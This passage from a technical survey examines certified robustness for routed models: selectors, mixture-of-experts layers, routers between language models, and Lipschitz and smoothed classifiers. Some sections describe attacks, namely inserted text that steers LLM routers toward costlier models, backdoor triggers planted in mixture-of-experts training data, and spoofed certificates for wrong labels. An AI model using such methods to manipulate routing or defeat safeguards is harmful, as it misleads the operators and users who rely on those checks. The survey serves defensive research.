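Suppose x is an image on which the original model has the guarantee, and z is within ε/2 of x. The search has at least one accepted point to find, because x itself is accepted and lies close enough to z. Every point the search can find lies within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so the original model either labels it correctly or rejects it. The search uses only accepted points, so the label it returns is correct.

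Step 2 is difficult because finding an accepted point in the ball is an intractable optimization problem when the model is a neural network. The construction therefore doesn't give a practical classifier, but it requires no additional training data. Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classification more than computation does, so we should be as suspicious of a surprisingly strong detector as of a surprisingly strong classifier. Of 14 published detection methods he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For one method, the claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

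The reverse construction is practical with a certified classifier. The model answers only when it can certify its label at radius ε/2, and otherwise rejects. Suppose it answers at both an image x and a point z within ε of x. The midpoint between them lies in both certified balls, so the two labels must be the same. This lowers natural accuracy, because the model rejects every unaltered image that it cannot certify.

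Tramèr compared certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations:

| Radius ε | Correct or rejected at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The first column of results comes from Sheikholeslami and colleagues. Tramèr considers his reduction less informative for certified methods, because with unlimited computation, one could always certify a robust classifier by exhaustive search. Still, the close match suggests that allowing rejection roughly doubles the radius and adds little else. The jointly trained network does have an advantage at 8/255, where it answers 44.4% of unaltered images correctly, while the other classifier would answer 39% correctly if it rejected every image it could not certify.

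### Comparison of the designs

| Design | Guarantee throughout the ball | What one must prove | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded mixing | the robust model's label | the weight a stays above a minimum greater than 0.5, and the robust model's margin exceeds (1 − a)/a at that minimum | corrections where the robust model is confident but wrong, and part of its certified radius |
| Weighted voting | the winning label | certified votes for the label exceed all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival | the savings from running one component, and most of the benefit of an uncertified core network |
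| Rejection | the correct label or no label | no wrong class ever beats both the correct class and the rejection class | an answer for every input, since an attacker can force rejections |

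## Do these certificates extend to mixture-of-experts networks and routers between language models?

ACE, ACES and cascades choose one component per input. A mixture-of-experts network, the design behind many large language models, makes a separate choice for every token (a word, part of a word, or patch of an image) in every routed layer. The rule for reachable components still holds, but too many components may be reachable to check one by one. Most published work therefore reports accuracy under attack, and the few proofs cover simplified routers.

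### How top-k routing works

A mixture-of-experts layer contains N small networks, called experts, and a router. Each token arrives as a list of numbers h, from which the router computes a probability for every expert:

p = softmax(W·h)

Here W is a learned matrix. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and sums their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

The output can jump where the router's choice of experts changes. Suppose the router picks k = 2 experts and gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An arbitrarily small perturbation can then decide whether B or C joins A. If B's output is 2 and C's is −2, switching between them changes the layer's output by 0.25 × 4 = 1. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so dividing a margin by that constant gives no certificate.

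The number of possible routing paths also multiplies with each layer. There are 28 ways to choose 2 of 8 experts, so a token that passes through 32 such layers can take any of 28³² paths. The table compares this example with two published language models, using the layer and expert counts that Wang and colleagues list.

| Network | Layers | Experts chosen | Choices per layer | Paths for one token |
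|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 32 | 2 of 8 | 28 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 2 of 16 | 120 | 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 4 of 60 | 487,635 | 3 × 10¹³⁶ |

For a text of ten tokens, one has to raise the last column to the tenth power.

A certifier can avoid listing the paths by merging them after each layer. If the network rescales the chosen probabilities to add up to 1, the layer's output is a weighted average of the chosen experts' outputs, so it lies between the lowest and highest limits of the experts that might be chosen. The work then grows with the number of layers instead of the number of paths, but the bounds become loose. If one expert's output lies in [1.0, 1.2] and another's in [−0.4, −0.1], the merged interval is [−0.4, 1.2], more than five times as wide as either. With this wider interval as input to the next router, the certifier can rule out fewer experts, and the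 bounds widen again.

### A Lipschitz bound for soft routing

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, avoided the jumps by analysing soft routing, in which every expert runs and the output is Σ pᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x). They proved that the slope of this function at x is at most

Σ pᵢ·Lᵢ + ‖Σ pᵢ·fᵢ·(sᵢ − s̄)‖

where Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, sᵢ is the router's weight vector for that expert, and s̄ is the average of these vectors, weighted by probability. The first term comes from the experts and the second from the router. With two experts, the second term equals

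p₁·p₂·|f₁ − f₂|·‖s₁ − s₂‖

The term is large where the router gives the experts similar probabilities and their outputs differ widely, and it is zero where their outputs are equal. For example, if two experts output 3 and −1, each has probability one half, and the router's vectors are 10 apart, the term is 0.25 × 4 × 10 = 10.

This proof does not extend to top-k routing, because its bound grows without limit as the soft router approaches a hard choice. For example, multiplying the router's vectors by 100 makes soft routing behave almost like a choice of one expert, but it also raises the term in the bound from 10 to 1,000.

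A second theorem by Puigcerver and colleagues compares linear experts with a single linear model. If the training data lie in E perpendicular subspaces and each expert receives one of them, the experts' Lipschitz constants can be smaller by a factor of √E, so four experts could halve the constant. But the theorem assumes fixed routing, so it does not cover attacks on the selector. The advantage also depends on the data. Puigcerver and colleagues give an example with mirrored inputs in which the experts have larger constants than the single model.

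Removing the jumps may not make a network much more robust in practice. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a smoothed version of a language model with 16 experts. The smoothed version had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on both attacked text (42.85 compared with 44.18) and unaltered text (34.35 compared with 35.52). The attack raised perplexity by about 24% to 25% in both models, so the gain came mostly from better prediction in general.

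### Stable predictions despite changed routes

Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked a network with hard routing. They replaced every second feedforward layer of a vision transformer with 32 experts and routed each token to 2 of them. On ImageNet, the new network misclassified 17.8% of unaltered images, compared with 19.3% for the original, and it remained more accurate under a wide range of ℓ∞ perturbations.

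The attacks changed many of the routes. For each token, Puigcerver and colleagues divided the number of experts used both before and after the attack by the number used at either time. They then subtracted the average of these ratios from 1 to get a rate of change. In the first routed layer, this rate reached about 0.2 under projected gradient descent and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a stronger version that adjusts its step size. Replacing one of a token's two experts counts as 0.67 and replacing both counts as 1, so a rate of 0.5 means that between half and three quarters of the tokens changed at least one expert.

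Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts give similar outputs near the router's boundaries, which would keep |f₁ − f₂| small where the choice changes. This plausibly explains a measurement, but a certificate would need a proof that the experts reachable around a particular image lead to the same label.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) tries to produce this kind of tolerance through training. It tests the result by sending each token to the middle-ranked experts instead of the top-ranked ones and measuring the loss. This test again gives evidence but no guarantee.

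Capacity limits raise a separate difficulty, because an expert can drop the excess when too many tokens choose it. If a system processes several users' images together, one user's image could therefore affect the prediction for another's, and a perturbation ball around a single image does not cover this effect. Puigcerver and colleagues found no significant benefit to an attacker from unbalancing the load, but they attacked the whole network's loss and did not certify anything.

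### Training the router and the experts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the robustness of the routers and the predictions separately. They converted a ResNet-18 so that a router in each layer chose one of two experts, each made of half the layer's channels. They counted the routers as robust on an image if an attack did not change the expert chosen in any layer.

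They first trained only the routers against attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 37.64%, but an ordinary network the size of one path reached 47.68% with adversarial training. The routers kept all their choices under attack on 76.27% of the 10,000 test images. This share consists of 31.74% that the network classified correctly and 44.53% on which the attack changed the label without changing the route, so certifying the routers alone could not have protected the second group.

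They then trained the experts as well. This made predictions more robust but the routers less robust, because the routers had learned to work with the earlier experts. Chen and colleagues therefore alternate, updating the routers with the experts fixed, then the experts with the routers fixed. Accuracy under attack was 51.83% with this method, compared with 45.57% when both trained together. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 45.13% and 40.42%. All of these results are measurements under attack rather than certificates.

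In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the experts or the router are more vulnerable to attack. Each network had four experts and a router that chose one of them for the whole image. They optimised each perturbation against the experts, the router or the whole network, then applied it to the whole network. The table gives the resulting accuracies at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet.

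| Dataset | Attack | Unaltered images | Whole network attacked | Experts attacked | Router attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | gradient descent | 92.14% | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 92.14% | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |
| TinyImageNet | gradient descent | 82.05% | 34.53% | 29.21% | 59.00% |
| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 82.05% | 14.24% | 26.11% | 58.95% |

Attacking the experts did more damage than attacking the router on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the experts' greater complexity, since the router is a single layer. But attacking the router still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 37 percentage points.

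The table also shows that accuracy under attack can greatly overestimate robustness. The perturbations aimed at the experts left the whole CIFAR-10 network only 3.11% accurate, so its true robustness cannot be higher than that. The attack on the whole network missed most of these perturbations and left accuracy at 52.54%. A hard choice of expert gives the attack no gradient to follow. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with soft routing during the attack, accuracy fell to 46.02%, still far above 3.11%. Attacks on other networks with hard routing may overestimate robustness in the same way.

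To strengthen the experts, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the second-ranked expert's output. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the gradient attack on the whole network from 53.74% with ordinary adversarial training to 69.09%, but lowered accuracy under the router attack from 78.91% to 72.28%. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, strengthening the experts made the router more vulnerable.

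Robust experts help only if the router sends inputs to them. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, trained a network with 48 experts on graph data and tested it with a backdoor attack, which plants a trigger in the training data. About 20% of the experts resisted the trigger, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the affected samples to them.

### What the certified bounds assume about the router

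Zhang and colleagues also derive certified radii. For a robust mixture that predicts class y, their Theorem 5.4 gives the smallest value, over all other classes k, of

(F_y(x) − F_k(x)) / Σ(rᵢ·Mᵢ + aᵢ(x)·Lᵢ)

where aᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, rᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of that weight, Lᵢ is the expert's Lipschitz constant and Mᵢ is an upper limit on the expert's score for y.

The theorem requires a router whose weights change gradually. The router in the experiments chooses one expert, so its weights jump between 0 and 1 and no finite rᵢ exists. The bound therefore does not apply to the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, and they report no certified accuracy.

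The proof also has a gap, because it limits how far the score of y can fall but not how far the score of k can rise. For example, a single expert might score y at 0.6 − t and k at 0.4 + t, where t is the perturbation. The margin is 0.2 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives a radius of 0.2, but the label changes just beyond t = 0.1.

Their Theorem 5.5 does account for both changes. It applies bounded mixing to a standard mixture of experts and a robust one, and it needs no assumption about the standard model's routing. But the robust model must have a Lipschitz router, so the theorem does not cover the tested networks either.

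A hard router can have a certificate if its scores, as opposed to its choices, have a Lipschitz constant L. Let g be the gap between the lowest score among the chosen experts and the highest score among the others. Each score changes by at most L·d when the router's input moves by d, so the same k experts stay selected as long as d is less than

g / (2L)

With g = 0.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.15. *L2R* (2026) describes a router with controlled scores of this kind. Under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02, the top expert stayed the same 98.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a version with unbounded scores. Stability under random noise is easier to achieve than stability under a worst-case perturbation.

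The radius applies to the router's input, not to the original image or text. One would have to certify the layers in order, because choosing a different expert in an early layer can move a later router's input by much more than 0.15.

### Certifying a pool of experts

CertMoE, the method by Wang and colleagues, aims to cover routing in every layer. It works with text classifiers built from language models, and its perturbation ball contains every text that differs from the original in at most d words. The method has four steps:

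1. Mask a random 20% of the words, many times, and record which experts each layer uses most often across the text.
2. Form a pool of the most frequently used experts in each layer, and estimate how many changed words would leave the top k inside the pool.
3. Restrict the network to these pools, and certify its majority label under random masking.
4. Return the smallest of the radii.

The pool is essential because no input received a certificate when Wang and colleagues required the top k experts to stay exactly the same in a test on Qwen1.5-MoE.

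The evaluation compared CertMoE with ordinary masking on 100 texts from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and used three attacks to look for counterexamples. The table converts the reported percentages into counts.

| Model | Certificates, ordinary masking | Refuted | Certificates, CertMoE | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 31 | 64 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 | 35 | 44 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94 | 34 | 38 | 0 |

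On Qwen1.5-MoE, CertMoE eliminated 27 of the 31 refuted certificates and lost only three of the others. Some of this improvement may come from smaller radii, which give an attacker fewer texts to try. The samples are also small, so even with no counterexample among 38 certificates, the true share that these attacks can refute could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence.

The masking rate is a simpler explanation for the refuted certificates than routing. If 20% of the words are masked, a changed word remains in about 80% of the copies. An attacker who changes one word might therefore change about 80% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the label. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to routing because they believe that smoothing assumes a fixed network, but smoothing works for any base classifier, including a routed one.

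The methods obtain larger radii by multiplying this 80% by an estimated probability that the affected copies vote a given way. CertMoE's routing step defines this probability using the attacker's text, which the certifier does not have, so the result is an estimate rather than a proof. Testing a language model without experts at the same masking rate would show how much of the problem comes from routing.

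CertMoE's pools also apply to the text as a whole, while the network routes each token separately. Suppose nine of ten tokens use experts 1 and 2, and the tenth uses experts 7 and 8. Experts 1 and 2 are the most frequent, so a small pool may omit 7 and 8 even though the network runs them. The restricted network can then give a different answer from the original. To avoid this, a certificate would have to cover, for each token, every expert it can be routed to.

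### Routers between language models

Some services put a router in front of several complete language models to send easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. This router has a simpler structure because it makes one choice per input, as a text classifier whose labels are the names of the models. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that added text can steer such routers.

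A certificate first needs a set of perturbations. The word-replacement ball in CertMoE is a poor fit because it contains only texts of the same length as the original and so excludes added text. If the set allows insertions, a certifier cannot test every member. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens to the end of a query.

The perturbation set must also match what the attacker can change. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a paying customer may try to get the expensive model's answers at the cheap model's price. That customer writes the entire query, so there is no benign original on which to center a perturbation ball. A certificate is more useful when someone other than the customer controls a limited part of the text, such as a quotation from a web page.

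### Certifying the choice of language model

Random deletion can certify a router against inserted words. The smoothed router makes many copies of the query, keeping each word with probability q and deleting the rest, and returns the model that the original router chooses most often for these copies. Suppose the original router chooses the cheap model for at least a fraction p of the copies, and an attacker inserts m words anywhere in the query.

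A copy contains none of the inserted words with probability (1 − q)^m. Such copies have the same distribution as copies of the original query, so the cheap model keeps at least a share of

(1 − q)^m · p

The choice is certified if this share exceeds one half. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the share is at least 0.505 after six words are inserted, so the certificate covers six words but not seven. With q = 0.5, it does not cover even one inserted word.

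The router must therefore base its choice on about a tenth of the words. A 20-word query would shrink to two words on average, which is rarely enough to judge its difficulty, though a 1,000-word document would still have about 100.

### What should the certificate preserve?

The least demanding property is that the router chooses the same model. It requires no certificate for the language models and limits costs. Suppose a query costs 1 cent on the cheap model and 20 cents on the expensive one. If the router is certified to choose the cheap model for 60% of queries and the expensive model for 10%, and its choice is uncertified for the other 30%, an attacker limited to the stated perturbations can raise the average cost to at most 0.6 + 2 + 6 = 8.6 cents. Cost is the main concern in the attack by Shafran and colleagues, which did not reduce the quality of the answers.

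Preserving the answer is harder. The general rule requires every reachable model to give the same answer throughout the perturbation set. This makes sense for a task with a few possible labels, but a language model may reword its answer after any edit to the query, even if the meaning stays the same.

A third option is to bound the loss of quality, which would let the router switch between models that are both good enough. This requires a lower bound on the quality of every reachable model for every perturbed query. Scores on the original query are not enough, because the perturbation may also reduce the score of the model the router switches to. If the expensive model scores 0.9 on the original query and the cheap one scores 0.7, an attack that switches the query to the cheap model could lower the score by more than 0.2.

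A single search for work from 2025 and 2026, which may have missed papers, found no certified router between language models and no smoothed text classifier used as a router. Certified routers and certified text classifiers do exist separately. Sun and colleagues certify a router between image classifiers, and *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a study of attacks on cascades of language models, cites text classifiers certified against word and symbol substitutions.

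A simpler defence is to keep the user's text out of the routing decision. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends routing on trusted information, such as the task type the calling program declares and the customer's account tier. Changes to the text then cannot affect the selector's choice, so its part of the certificate needs no computation. But the selector also cannot distinguish easy queries from hard ones of the same declared type, which gives up much of the saving from routing by difficulty.

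## Is a certified selector worth its cost beside a single certified model?

A selector is worth adding only if the routed model reaches a combination of natural and certified accuracy that a single certified model cannot. Judging this requires knowing which inputs each published percentage covers.

### Reading one row of results

At θ = 0.1, ACES had a natural accuracy of 80.0% on the 500 ImageNet photographs that Horváth and colleagues tested. The table groups these photographs by certification result at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0.

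| Group | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choice certified, label correct and certified | 141 | 28.2% |
| Choice certified, label wrong or uncertified | 18 | 3.6% |
| Choice of the certification network not certified | 341 | 68.2% |

The 341 images in the last row have no guarantee at this radius. The core network has no certificate, so an answer can be certified only when the selector's choice of the certification network is also certified. Certified accuracy at a positive radius therefore cannot exceed the certified selection rate. With the same selector, a better label certificate could add at most the 18 images in the middle row.

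ACES classified 400 of the 500 images correctly (80.0%), but 259 of those correct answers have no certificate at radius 1.0. Only the remaining 141 count toward its certified accuracy of 28.2%.

The 80.0% average also does not show the core network's accuracy on the images it receives. The certification network answered 225 images and got at least 168 right, since that many were correct with a certificate at radius 0.25. This leaves between 175 and 232 correct answers among the other 275 images, nearly all of which went to the core network. Its accuracy on those images was between 64% and 84%, compared with 83.4% on the whole test set. The lower end is more likely because the selector sends the easier images to the certification network. A user who receives an answer without a certificate should therefore probably trust it less than the 80.0% suggests.

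### What each increase in the threshold buys

Each increase in θ adds fewer certificates and reduces natural accuracy more than the one before. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the selection rate and certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

| Change in θ | Certified selection rate | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | +31.8 | +28.2 | −3.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | +16.0 | +7.6 | −4.6 |
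| 0.2 to 0.3 | +15.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | +34.6 | +2.8 | −11.6 |

The first step gains about eight points of certified accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost, while the third gains only half a point for each point lost. Beyond θ = 0.2, most images the selector sends to the certification network are ones that the network cannot certify correctly.

### What an evaluation should report

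Natural and certified accuracy alone do not reveal any of this. An evaluation of a routed model should also include:

- the certified selection rate at every radius, which shows whether the selector or the certification network limits certified accuracy;
- the share of abstentions, with and without an attack, since an attacker may be able to force them;
- the accuracy of the core network on the inputs it actually receives;
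- accuracy under attacks on the selector and the components together;
- the running cost, both on average and for the slowest inputs.

A joint attack on an image that the certification network normally answers could try to raise the entropy above θ while also pushing the core network towards a wrong label. CasA did something similar for cascades. An evaluation that attacks only the certification network misses such joint attacks.

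Average certification time can hide slow inputs. Sun and colleagues timed certification with 10,000 noisy copies on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Ordinary smoothing took 14.07 seconds per input, and their certified choice of noise level raised this to 22.58 seconds. Multiscale, a competing method that runs a cascade of smoothed models, averaged 20.21 seconds but took 42.21 seconds for inputs that went through three rounds.

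Thresholds also need a separate set of images for tuning. Kaulen and colleagues note that tuning settings on the test set is common in certified training. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's range of accuracy pairs on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 became strictly worse. Choosing θ on the test set could inflate the results of a routed model in the same way.

### Single smoothed models on ImageNet

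Soon after ACES was published, a single model surpassed many of its results. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) applied denoised smoothing with a diffusion model and a large pretrained classifier. The table compares its certified accuracies, as Sun and colleagues report them, with those of Dual Randomized Smoothing and ACES. All radii are ℓ2, and accuracy at radius 0 serves as natural accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

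| Model | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing, same classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| ACES, θ = 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
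| ACES, θ = 0.2 | 75.0% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The single denoised model has nearly the same natural accuracy as ACES with θ = 0.2, but it certifies 23.2 percentage points more images at radius 0.5 and 16.6 more at radius 1.0, even though ACES had the advantage of ten times as many noisy copies per image.

These figures reflect the networks used as much as the choice between a selector and a single model. The denoised model has a classifier with 305 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million, while ACES used a far smaller network, a ResNet50, for certification. A fairer test of the selector would use the denoised model as the certification network in ACES.

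The natural accuracy left to recover would then be smaller. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports 88.6% accuracy for the classifier without smoothing. That is 14.2 points above the smoothed model, compared with a gap of 26.2 points between the core and certification networks in the original ACES experiment. At θ = 0.1, ACES recovered 87% of its gap and kept 67% of the certificates at radius 1.0. The same proportions here would give a natural accuracy of about 87% and a certified accuracy of about 35% at that radius. This is only a projection, but it suggests that a selector could still offer a combination of natural and certified accuracy that the single model does not.

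A selector that chooses between smoothed models has a different purpose, which is to provide certificates at both small and large radii. In the table, fine-tuned dual smoothing certifies fewer images than the single model with σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, but it certifies 17.0% at radius 2.0, where that model certifies none. Without fine-tuning, it certifies fewer images at radius 1.5 than either single model, even though it chooses between the same two noise levels. Some images get a poor noise level, and others lose part of their radius because the choice is hard to certify. A single model is better for someone who needs certificates at only one moderate radius.

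Single smoothed models may since have improved further. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better robustness after adapting the classifier to the errors the denoiser introduces. Certification may also come to need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, using a linear approximation of the network around each input. If this also worked for the selector's vote, it would speed up certification for both routed and single models.

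### Lipschitz models

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that smoothing's false-certificate rate, typically below 0.1%, is still too high for security-critical uses. If an attacker can submit a thousand variants of an image, a limit of 0.1% per input allows one false certificate on average.

The LipNeXt networks of Hu and colleagues give deterministic certificates from a single run. The main layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Hu and colleagues keep the matrices orthogonal during training by updating them directly on the set of orthogonal matrices. They replace convolutions with a shift of some features by one position, which mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image without changing the length of the feature vector. These choices let them train networks with up to two billion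 parameters.

On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the largest network had a natural accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. A version trained for radius 36/255 (about 0.14) reached 57.0% natural and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. ACES at θ = 0.1 still has higher natural and certified accuracy at radius 1.0, but its certificates are probabilistic.

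The results are much stronger on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained with additional synthetic images, reached 92.7% natural accuracy. It certified 81.7% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

These figures cannot be compared directly with ACE's, which are for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) shows how misleading comparisons across norms can be. Its network certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but an ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 21.0%.

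The norms can be converted, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the furthest points of the ℓ∞ ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of

(2/255)·√3072 ≈ 111/255

An ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers the whole ℓ∞ ball. Extrapolating the decline in LipNeXt's certified accuracy from a radius of 108/255 to 111/255 gives about 55%. ACE's published result is 27.5% certified accuracy and 90.1% natural accuracy, so LipNeXt, a single network, appears to beat it on both measures.

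A selector could add little natural accuracy to this network. The accurate CIFAR-10 model that Bai and colleagues used for mixing reached 98.50%, which is 5.8 points higher. But on ImageNet at radius 1.0, an accurate core network could more than double LipNeXt's natural accuracy.

### Bound propagation

For certificates computed directly in the ℓ∞ norm, De Palma reports that his method, CC-Dist, reaches 81.6% natural accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. CC-Dist trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of a teacher network trained against attacks. Its natural accuracy is 8.5 points lower than ACE's, but it certifies more than twice as many images.

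Progress has been slower at larger radii. At 8/255, CC-Dist reaches 55.2% natural and 35.1% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that plain interval bound training, a method from 2018, is still competitive when carefully tuned. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks do better at this radius.

His teacher networks also show where a selector might help. They are more accurate than the certifiable networks but have almost no certificates on CIFAR-10, which is typical of a core network.

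| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certifiable network, natural | Teacher, natural | Gap | Teacher, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 88.2% | 6.7 points | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.1% | 78.2% | 23.0 points | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.8% | 47.2% | 3.4 points | 34.2% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.2% | 40.3% | 12.1 points | 25.3% |

On TinyImageNet, the gap is too small for a selector to gain much. A selector could add far more at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but its choice would have to stay stable over a much larger ball. An ordinary core network would widen every gap, but attacks usually reduce the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero. If a teacher were the core network, the uncertified answers would at least have some measured resistance to attack.

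A selector is most useful when the best certified model is too inaccurate on ordinary inputs and the user can accept many answers without a certificate. If the certified model is already accurate enough, adding a selector mainly adds computation and leaves fewer answers certified.

### What a certificate tells the user

In a test, the certifier starts from an unaltered image, but in use it receives an image z that an attacker may already have changed from an original x. If z has a certificate of radius r and the attacker changed x by at most r, then x lies in the certified ball around z, so the model would have given x the same label.

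The user can therefore infer that the attack did not change the answer, but only by assuming a limit on the attack's size. The user cannot tell from the certificate whether z was altered, by how much, or whether the label is correct. If ACES classifies 80% of the original inputs correctly, an attacker limited to r can get a wrong answer with a valid certificate of radius r only on the other 20%.

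An attacker can also make the certificate disappear. When no certificate appears, the user cannot tell whether the image was difficult from the start or an attacker altered it. Requiring a certified radius twice the size of the attack keeps the certificate from disappearing, both for a smoothed model and for a cascade with a suitable certifier. An image with a certified radius of 1.0 keeps a radius of at least 0.5 after an attack of size 0.5, apart from sampling error. For ACES at θ = 0.1, requiring the doubled radius lowers the share of images with a correct, certified label from 32.6% to 28.2%.

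### Certificates for wrong labels

An attacker who ignores the assumed perturbation limit can obtain a certificate for a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, called these spoofed certificates. Their attack makes changes that people hardly notice but that move the image well outside the certified ball around the original. It searches for an image surrounded by others with the same wrong label, so that the certifier issues a certificate for that label.

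The certificate is valid because the label is constant around the altered image, but it is not evidence that nobody tampered with the image.

Small changes to every pixel can add up to a large ℓ2 distance. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by one of its 255 steps moves the photograph by

(1/255)·√150528 ≈ 1.52

This is already outside a ball of radius 1.0, although few people would see any difference. Brightening alone may not change the label, but it shows how large a change an attacker can make that still looks harmless.

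A certified selector does not prevent spoofing. The entropy rule tends to choose the certification network when that network is confident under noise, and the network can be confident in the wrong label on a spoofed image. A separate selector network predicts whether certification will succeed, and certification does succeed on a spoofed image. Either selector may therefore send the image to the certification network, and the routed model then returns the wrong label with a valid certificate for both the routing choice and the label.
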